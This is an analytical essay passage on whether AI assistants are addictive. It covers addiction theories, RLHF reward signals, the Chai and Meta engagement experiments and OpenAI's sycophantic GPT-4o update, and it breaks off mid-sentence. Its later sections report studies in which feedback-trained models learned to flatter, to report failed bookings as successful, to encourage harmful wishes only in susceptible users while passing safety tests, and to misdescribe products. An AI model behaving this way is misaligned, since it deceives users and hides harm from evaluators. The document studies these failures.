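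The model's predictions differ from Becker and Murphy's. As a person takes more of a drug, its price should matter less to her, which Redish argues would not happen if addiction were rational. In the simulations, raising the cost reduced drug-taking about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards. A large enough alternative reward can still outweigh the drug, which may be why paying people to stay off cocaine works for some of them. The model implies that such payments should work best early on. Redish predicted that cocaine would not show blocking, because its effect always registers as better than expected, so evidence of blocking would count against the model. The model also predicts dopamine release at both the drug and a signal associated with it, which had already been observed in rats trained with cocaine.

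Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really rises forever, because the brain adapts to the drug. When he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, values stayed finite and the other results were similar. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (2008), Redish, Jensen and Johnson later took a broader view of what can go wrong. Dudhabhate and Costa report that researchers still debate whether errors that learning can't cancel explain addiction at all.

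A conversation with an assistant involves no such chemical surge, and training for approval can't add one, so the D term in Redish's model doesn't apply. Help, company and praise are rewarding, but a user can learn to expect them, so the model predicts that an assistant's appeal will level off at whatever its replies are worth to her. That level could be high. Training for approval can raise r, and the appeal could rise if the developer releases a better or more flattering version, but it would then level off again.

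AI assistants don't put a drug into the bloodstream, but neither do slot machines, and some people lose their homes gambling on them. Redish built the model for drugs, and it leaves out whatever makes gambling addictive, so it can't show that assistants are safe.

### Wanting and liking

A different theory more easily accommodates addictions without drugs. Robinson and Berridge first published it in 1993 and restate it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and argue that dopamine produces wanting but not liking. Repeated use of a drug can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system increasingly reactive to the drug and to anything associated with it, a change they call sensitisation. The person then wants the drug more without enjoying it more.

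The clearest evidence that wanting and liking can occur without each other comes from rats. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Researchers have also produced wanting without liking. They stimulated part of rats' brains whenever the rats encountered an electrified rod, and the rats then climbed over a barrier to reach the rod and touched it repeatedly, although it gave them a painful shock each time.

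Human evidence also suggests, though less directly, that wanting and liking are separate. People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate the taste of milkshakes as highly as other people do. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose so low that they insisted it was a placebo, and they believed they were pressing the real placebo button just as often. A ten-year study of drinkers found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. These studies concern drugs and sweet tastes, so they do not establish whether wanting and liking separate in the same way for conversation. Trials can test this by asking users about each.

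Sensitisation can last for years after someone stops using a drug, and cues trigger it. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes in the middle of a long flight, but start to as landing approaches. The theory is meant to explain addiction only in the minority of users who develop it, which Robinson and Berridge put at 25 to 40% of those who try heroin.

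Robinson and Berridge admit that they contributed to a misunderstanding of their theory, because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. The restatement clarifies that the theory requires only that wanting grow faster than liking. A chatbot user who enjoys it as much as ever but feels a growing urge to open it would therefore fit the theory as well as one who has stopped enjoying it. A user with such an urge might see the app's icon and want to open it even when she has nothing to ask.

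Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory. Some other researchers think addiction involves too little dopamine activity rather than too much, and cite brain scans that show fewer dopamine receptors in people with addictions. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could have reduced the receptors, and that scans are poorly suited to detecting sensitisation because people don't expect to find drugs in a scanner. Both replies are plausible, but the second makes the theory harder to test because any negative scan can be attributed to the setting.

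### Tolerance and withdrawal

In an older theory of addiction, the brain counters a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant one to restore balance. With repeated use, the pleasant effect stays the same, but the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer. Suppose the first dose gives 10 units of pleasure and the brain's response takes away 2. The person feels 8 while the drug is working and −2 for a while afterwards. A few months later, the response takes away 7, so she feels only 3 from the same dose and −7 when it wears off. The smaller effect is tolerance, and the bad feeling afterwards is withdrawal. In this theory, people with addictions keep taking the drug mainly to avoid feeling bad.

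Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to avoid withdrawal, but doubt that this is the main problem. Cocaine causes fairly mild withdrawal, and people often relapse months after withdrawal ends. Tolerance and withdrawal usually fade within weeks, whereas sensitisation persists. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, tolerance can hide sensitisation while someone is still using the drug, so craving becomes stronger after a few weeks without it. A study that took people's chatbots away for three days might therefore detect withdrawal but miss a lasting change in wanting.

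An accountant who frets when ChatGPT goes down may be in withdrawal, or she may just miss a quick way to write letters. Only withdrawal would suggest that her brain had adapted in the way this theory describes. If she is in withdrawal, she should feel bad even when she has no letters to write, and she should feel better after a few weeks even if the letters are no easier. If she just misses a useful tool, she should be annoyed only when she has letters to write.

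### How gambling can become addictive

Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, but now believe that some vulnerable people become sensitised without taking drugs. In brain scans, compulsive gamblers react more strongly than other people to images and sounds associated with gambling. This fits the theory, but because these people already gambled compulsively when they were scanned, the scans can't show whether the stronger reaction came before or after the gambling.

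Medicines for Parkinson's disease provide better evidence about cause. Patients who don't take them are less likely than other people to have behavioural addictions. Among those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, and some start to gamble, shop or use the internet compulsively. The activities are the same as before, so the change must be in the patients. This shows that dopamine can turn an ordinary activity into a compulsion, but because a drug caused the change, it doesn't explain how people who take no medication become addicted to gambling.

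Uncertainty may be part of the explanation. Suppose a machine pays 2 on half of all plays and nothing on the rest. The player learns to expect 1, as she would from a guaranteed reward of 1. But however long she plays, each win is still a surprise, with a δ of 2 − 1 = 1, and each loss gives a δ of −1. These errors average zero, so the machine's value doesn't keep climbing as a drug's does in Redish's model.

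Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which a cue that led to food half the time attracted rats more strongly than one that always did. Uncertain food rewards also made rats react more strongly to amphetamine later, as though they had already been taking a drug. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, however, mice that got sugar water after only half of the tones licked less than half as much in anticipation as mice that always got it, although both groups had about the same dopamine response to the tone. Perhaps uncertainty makes the cue more attractive without making animals work harder for the reward.

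Slot machines pay out on a variable-ratio schedule, in which the reward comes after an unpredictable number of attempts. Animals on such a schedule respond quickly and continue long after the rewards stop, partly because they have little evidence that anything has changed. When each press of a lever has a one-in-ten chance of delivering food, twenty presses in a row will fail 12% of the time, whereas even one failure is informative if the lever has always delivered food.

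### Are chatbots like slot machines?

Morgan and Ackerman (2026), in *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, compare chatbots with social media, games and the box in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained rats to press a lever for food. They argue that companies increasingly use praise, responsiveness and continuity between conversations to keep people talking. They think the risk is greatest in creative work, because someone who shares a half-finished poem is unusually open to influence. Their position paper reports no measurements. It cites Yankouskaya and colleagues to support the claim that chatbots can draw users into dependency, but that paper was a call for research.

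The three features they name are not much like a slot machine's. A chatbot that calls every idea brilliant is more like a lever that delivers food at every press, which rats in Skinner's box pressed until they were full. The user should soon come to expect constant praise and, by the prediction-error account, then learn nothing more from it. The praise may still please her and mislead her about her poem. But if unpredictability is what makes gambling so hard to stop, an assistant that praised one idea in five would be more worrying than one that praised them all.

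Other features of chatbots are less predictable. The program usually picks words partly at random, so the same request can produce a dull answer one time and an excellent one the next. Generated code may or may not run. Someone who asks for a twentieth version of a picture, hoping this one will be perfect, is behaving quite like a gambler, unlike someone who asks how many grams are in a cup of flour. Users can also make good results more predictable by getting better at asking, whereas skill doesn't help at a slot machine.

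A fair test would vary how predictable the reward is while keeping the total reward the same. Experimenters could give one group an assistant that mildly praises every message and another group an assistant that strongly praises one message in five at random, then remove the praise from both. If the comparison with slot machines is right, the second group should keep coming back for longer. Experimenters could run the same test with picture quality, which may matter more to users than praise.

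Morgan and Ackerman also suggest that users may keep talking to a chatbot for "the next dopamine hit", but they cite no recordings of dopamine in chatbot users. For behavioural addictions, Robinson and Berridge describe scans of gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive sexual behaviour or pornography use, but none of people dependent on AI assistants. A brain response to a good answer would be weak evidence of addiction, because juice also produces a brain response in healthy monkeys. The evidence would be better if the brains of people who can't control their chatbot use responded more strongly to the sound of a chatbot's notification than those of people who use it just as much without trouble, especially if researchers had scanned both groups before they started using it.

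## The signals assistants are trained on

How often an assistant praises users' ideas depends largely on how its developer scores replies during training. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases those scores on people's judgements of the model's replies.

### From ratings to a trained model

The developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions and has it write several replies to the same request. A rater, usually someone whom the company pays and gives written guidelines, compares two of the replies and picks the better one. People can't rate every reply that training requires, so the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and a standard formula links the scores to the choices:

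P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with the same score each have a 50% chance of being picked. If, in 60% of comparisons, raters pick a reply that praises a flawed business plan over one that points out the flaw, the reward model will learn to score the praise about 0.41 higher.

Next, the developer trains the assistant to write replies that score well. The score alone would be a risky goal, because a reward model is reliable only for text like the examples it learned from. A model that changes too much may start to produce strange replies that score well by mistake. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the training procedure looks for the model that makes this quantity as large as possible:

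J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is a reply, and π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible reply. π₀ is the same model before this stage of training began. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over many requests and the replies that π generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under π and its probability under π₀, averaged over the replies that π generates. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as π gives more probability to replies that were unlikely under π₀. λ sets how heavily drift is penalised.

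The model that maximises J multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model praises flawed plans 20% of the time. With the score gap of 0.41, that share rises to 27% if λ is 1, to 49% if λ is 0.3, and to 94% if λ is 0.1. When the penalty is weak enough, a mild preference among raters becomes nearly uniform behaviour in the model, although real training only approximates this optimum.

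Companies usually combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists scores for whether replies are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for its models, and for whether users like them. Each score has a weight, and the weighted total takes the place of r. Knowing that a company trains on approval is therefore not enough to predict how its assistant will behave, because a small weight on users' reactions may have little effect, especially if the other scores favour honesty.

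### How far ahead each signal reaches

Developers can choose among signals with very different horizons:

| Signal | When the developer can record it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's preference | While the rater is reading | Replies that look better to someone who won't use them |
| A thumbs-up or heart | Seconds after the user reads the reply | Replies the user likes at first reading |
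| A continued conversation | Minutes later | Replies that prompt another message |
| A return the next day | One day later | Anything that brings the user back |
| Retention | One to several weeks later | Lasting use, whatever the reason for it |

Raters and users judge replies equally soon, but they know different things. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. This is a fair point, since only the user who asked for a quick supper knows that she has no oven. But she may also badly want to hear that her business plan is good, while the rater has no stake in it.

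Longer-term signals are harder to learn from. If a user sends 200 messages in her first week and is still active a month later, the developer has one data point for 200 replies and can't tell which of them brought her back. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much more difficult to model than immediate reactions. Developers therefore have a practical reason to train on what users like in the moment, even if they care about later results.

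A longer horizon isn't enough by itself, because retention still counts every return as a success. The developer could instead ask a user after four weeks whether she was glad to have used the assistant as much as she did. The horizon would be the same, but if she said no, her answer could count against the replies she received.

### Choosing between finished models

Companies also choose among models they have already trained. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives users one of two versions, compares the results and releases the version that did better. The test doesn't change the models themselves, but it acts as a second signal outside training because it helps decide which model everyone gets. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A company could leave engagement out of its training scores and still end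 up with a more engaging assistant, as long as the candidates differed in how engaging they were.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests will usually favour retention, because helpfulness is harder to measure and affects revenue less directly. This is a plausible guess about what companies measure. The essay also concedes that this kind of selection is weak, since each test gives only a yes or a no. Choosing the best of eight candidates gives as much information as three such answers, while a training run can score millions of replies. The decisions still add up, and the essay counts 92 changes in October 2025 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, although most changes to a programming tool probably have little to do with flattery.

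### Chai Research and longer conversations

Some developers have openly optimised for engagement. Chai Research runs an app with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company used customers' behaviour to make these chatbots more engaging. They considered engagement the most important property of a social chatbot. They trained reward models on past conversations to score replies. At each turn, the chatbot generated four replies and the app sent the user the one with the highest score, without using the scores to train the chatbot itself.

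In one experiment, they compared three reward models over thirty days, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would send another message. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a different one, and the last predicted whether the user would both continue and accept the reply. The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

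| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Accepting a reply is closer to approval than to engagement. Yet selecting for it improved retention about twice as much as selecting for continued conversation, but barely lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but not certain. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar conflict in Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, where users who had the longest conversations tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and people may have had one long conversation out of curiosity and then left.

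Explicit ratings were less useful to Chai. Users gave the top mark, four stars, to 84% of the replies they rated, so it did little to identify unusually good ones. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings made conversations 1% longer, which was indistinguishable from no effect. One that predicted ratings of three or more stars made them 10% longer, perhaps because it steered the chatbot away from bad replies.

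Chai's best reward models increased average conversation length by up to 70%. The paper has unfilled placeholders for a few of its numbers, and the chatbot was primitive by 2026 standards. Still, the live comparisons are good evidence that selecting replies by users' reactions can increase how much people use a chatbot. They are not evidence of addiction, because Irvine and colleagues treated longer conversations as a sign of enjoyment and didn't ask whether anyone wished they had stopped earlier.

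### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues went further and trained an assistant on its users' reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers considered several signals and chose hearts because they were numerous enough in total, clearly positive, and associated with later use.

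To test for that association, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active on days 8 to 14. When the share of replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of being active were 8% higher. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and a similar increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These differences are small. If half of all users normally return, 8% higher odds would mean that 52% do. The analysis controlled for first-day chatbot use, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and return more often.

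Meta thus chose an approval signal partly because it predicted engagement, which blurs the distinction between the two. But the training signal still covered only a few seconds. If a reply earned a heart but made the user less likely to return, training would still have made such replies more likely.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely give them hearts.

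Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model, one of Meta's language models. For each request, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drift. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models that had learned from expert raters. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million requests for each:

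| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means that about 128 in every 100,000 replies received a heart, compared with 100. That increase is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance, and the calculation treats every request as independent, although many must have come from the same people.

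Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the most heavily optimised one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. If the scores follow the usual preference formula, a drop of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the original model's reply about 56% of the time. That loss is modest, but the paper's summary is too generous in describing helpfulness and safety as maintained.

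The training mainly changed the assistant's tone. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone matters most and attachment is probably most likely to develop. The study didn't measure attachment and can't show whether users were better or worse off with the warmer model.

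The version of the assistant most heavily optimised for hearts began to end conversations for no reason, which is evidence against the idea that training on approval makes an assistant hard to leave. Users often give hearts to farewells, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When one user typed gibberish, the assistant said goodbye, and it kept saying goodbye as the gibberish continued. Both versions trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A developer who wanted people to keep talking would have trained the assistant to ask more questions and to avoid ending conversations.

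Approval and engagement can therefore diverge, at least within a conversation. They might still go together over weeks, since a user whose conversation ends warmly may be more willing to return. The paper reports how many hearts the three versions received but not how many users came back to each, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of an assistant that pleased people too much is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

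The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, improve the model's memory of earlier conversations and add more recent data. One of these changes added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and it believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

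Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

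*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure inside the company. If these employees are right, the sycophantic model did better on both parts of the outer signal, approval and engagement, unlike in Meta's case, where training for hearts produced unnecessary goodbyes.

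The accounts differ on what OpenAI's staff knew. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the testers' doubts.

They also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. The company's own explanation, that several changes combined, fits the way training works. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores honest criticism 0.4 higher than praise, and three separate changes each shift the balance by 0.15 towards praise. If the starting model is equally likely to do either and λ is 0.1, the trained model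 will praise 2% of the time with none of the changes, 8% with one, 27% with two and 62% with all three. Tests of each change alone would look reassuring. Removing any one of the three afterwards would cut praise from 62% to 27%, so any of them could look like the single cause. Blaming the thumbs signal alone may therefore be a mistake, even if it was necessary for what happened.

It is also unclear how new that signal was. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. Perhaps the update used them more directly or gave them more weight. The problem had probably started before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries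 note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, including the one that OpenAI went back to.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That would explain why a model that did well in the A/B test drew complaints within two days of its release, since flattery can be pleasant at first but irritating by the thirtieth reply. But the people who complained publicly may have been unusual, and most users may have kept liking the model. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to ask the same randomly chosen users what they think of the model on the first day and again two weeks later.

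A controlled comparison would require training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, as Meta did with hearts and other researchers have done with simulated users. Without such a comparison, the episode is good evidence that favourable user reactions can get a sycophantic model through a company's checks, but weaker evidence about what made the model sycophantic.

### User feedback after the rollback

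After restoring the earlier model, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and which some users found cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

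By December, competition from Google had grown more serious. Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of side projects (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). The longer text of the Wall Street Journal article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), quotes his instruction to make "better use of user signals". According to the reporters, these signals included one-click feedback. People involved in the training told them that, millions of times a day, ChatGPT asked users to compare two replies, and that OpenAI had used the results to train GPT-4o.

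According to the same article, this training produced a large increase in daily users. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models. This suggests the training made the model's replies more appealing without making it much more capable. The article's sources are anonymous. The extra users may also have come for clearer or better organised answers as well as for flattery. OpenAI told the reporters that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep feedback from having too much influence.

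The article shows that eight months after its mistake in April, OpenAI still considered users' immediate preferences valuable for training, and that at least some staff judged the results by the number of daily users. It does not show that the company repeated the mistake.

### What OpenAI discloses, and what advertising changes

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company doesn't try to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. It says OpenAI cares more about whether users did what they came to do, and that spending less time is often a good sign. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes returning shows that they found the product useful. The company was also working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether a user liked an answer in the moment.

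A company can keep a promise about time spent and still select for return visits. Someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day for a minute each time adds little to total time but many return visits. OpenAI's interpretation of returns is also too charitable, because people return to slot machines as well as to useful products such as dictionaries. To distinguish these cases, the company could ask a sample of frequent users whether they had meant to use ChatGPT as much as they did. Allcott and colleagues measured this gap between intended and actual use for social media.

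In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free plan or cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the commitment in stronger terms: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promises that advertisements will not influence the assistant's answers and that user trust will come before revenue. Neither post states how much weight OpenAI gives user feedback in training or return rates when choosing between models. Meta's researchers published how they weighted user feedback, but only for an experiment.

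Advertising has since become a larger part of the business. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format and better ways for advertisers to measure results. By then ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says advertisers can pay each time a user sees an advertisement or for each valid click.

When advertisers pay for views and clicks, OpenAI has a new reason to want more use. Under a fixed monthly subscription, an extra conversation adds to OpenAI's computing costs and brings in nothing, unless it makes the customer less likely to cancel. With advertising, an extra conversation is another chance to earn money, so OpenAI benefits from heavier use as well as from retention. This is an inference about incentives, which a company may resist, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has changed how it trains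 its models.

The incentive may also be weakest where the risk of addiction is greatest. Advertisers will pay more to reach someone choosing a mattress than someone discussing his loneliness late at night. OpenAI's January announcement ruled out advertisements near discussions of mental health, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company checks conversations to help keep advertisements away from emotionally vulnerable users. If those checks work, long conversations for companionship earn little directly, but they could still lead to advertising revenue later by keeping the user coming back until he wants to buy something.

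These disclosures concern OpenAI, and other companies may use different signals. Outside researchers could test part of what OpenAI says by sending the same requests from accounts with and without advertisements, then counting how often the replies flatter the user or invite another message. They would have to make sure both accounts used the same model. Even then, finding no difference would not rule out an effect of advertising, because OpenAI might have changed the model for everyone.

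## What models learn from immediate approval

Companies' disclosures don't show what an assistant would learn if it were trained only for users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this extreme case with simulated users. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training, reply to users with invented problems. Another language model played each user and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the Llama model on its best-rated and worst-rated replies, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

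No real person gave a rating. In the first experiments, the researchers also built every simulated user to be susceptible, meaning that the user would reward replies that were bad for them. The model learned something harmful in all four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
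| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To report failed bookings as successful, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A user who tried the harmful activity and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Before this training, the model agreed too readily about politics and sometimes gave poor advice on risky choices, but otherwise behaved well. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

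The four settings aren't equally convincing. Williams and colleagues call the one about risky choices unrealistic. The booking setting assumes the least about users, because any user who can't see the error message will be glad to read that her flight is booked. Even a sensible user may not find out until she gets to the airport, and if she gives a thumbs-up before then, she rewards the false report.

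### Singling out susceptible users

Few people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, most of whom gave good ratings to sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice. It could identify the susceptible users because their background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the result did not require that particular clue.

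Training favours encouraging only the users who want it. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and two users in a hundred want encouragement while the rest want sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice scores 98 − 2 = 96, and giving everyone encouragement scores 2 − 98 = −96. Encouraging only those two users and giving the rest sound advice scores 100.

The incentive remains even when susceptible users are rarer. In the previous section's formula for the best-scoring model, a reply's probability depends only on the scores for that request, so the best way to treat one user doesn't depend on how many others resemble her. When such users are rarer, the training procedure only has fewer examples to learn from.

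Two obvious safeguards only partly worked. Ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the therapy chatbot from encouraging harmful wishes. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the model stopped reporting failed bookings as successful and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect.

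Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original, probably because the tests include few users like those it had learned to single out. A company that relied on such tests could release a model like this without noticing the problem.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and a company would normally combine thumbs ratings with other signals, as Meta did with hearts. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a small minority of real users would give ratings like those of their simulated users. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't show how many such users there are or whether they would give enough ratings to matter.

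### Rating advice before and after the outcome

People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, and failed bookings are one example of this problem. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much this matters with a shopping task. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them before buying one or leaving with nothing.

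The researchers scored each result with a measure they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the buyer paid. For example, if the buyer needs an 8K television and pays $1,850 when the cheapest one costs $1,500, the purchase scores 0.81.

Liang and colleagues value a conversation with the chatbot in two ways. Its foresight value is the utility the customer expects, given what she believes when the conversation ends. Its hindsight value is the utility predicted by simulating what happens next, without relying on the chatbot's claims.

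Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution, and the cheapest costs $1,000. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. Now suppose it describes the $1,000 television as 8K, and she is 90% sure that this is true. She buys it, and the foresight value is her expected utility, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value is −1, because the television that arrives is not what she needed. If raters follow the usual preference formula, they will pick the false reply over the honest one 69% of the time before delivery, but only 27% afterwards.

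Training on ratings given before the outcome had the effect this example suggests. For one Llama 2 model, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average true utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a utility below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that didn't meet their needs.

The researchers then trained the same model on ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product had the required feature. Average true utility rose to 0.18, and satisfaction fell to 0.41. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate, since true utility was still 0.12 when the small Llama 2 model itself simulated the outcomes. A poor simulation is sometimes wrong, but the chatbot can't get a better rating by misleading the customer, because her beliefs don't affect the simulated outcome.

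Liang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 versions of the trained models on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

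| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the outcome. The simulated customers had strongly preferred the misleading chatbot, while these participants preferred it only slightly. The comparison is rough because the underlying models differed. Immediate ratings from people like these might not push a model towards falsehoods, but they would not discourage falsehoods either. The researchers also assigned the participants' shopping needs, and people may question a chatbot more closely when they really need the product.

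Hindsight is easiest to simulate when the outcome comes soon. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping the simulation after N steps is at most proportional to γ^(N+1), where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. If γ is 0.99 per day, rewards after the first 30 days carry 73% of the total weight, and rewards after the first year carry 2.5%. This hardly matters for a television, because the missing feature is obvious on the first day. The simulation would have to predict a year of someone's life to judge a chatbot that slowly replaced their friends, and there is little evidence that it could.

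### How far human ratings favour agreement

If real people rate agreeable replies only slightly higher, training on their ratings may still make a model much more agreeable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between replies. In each, they counted how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other:

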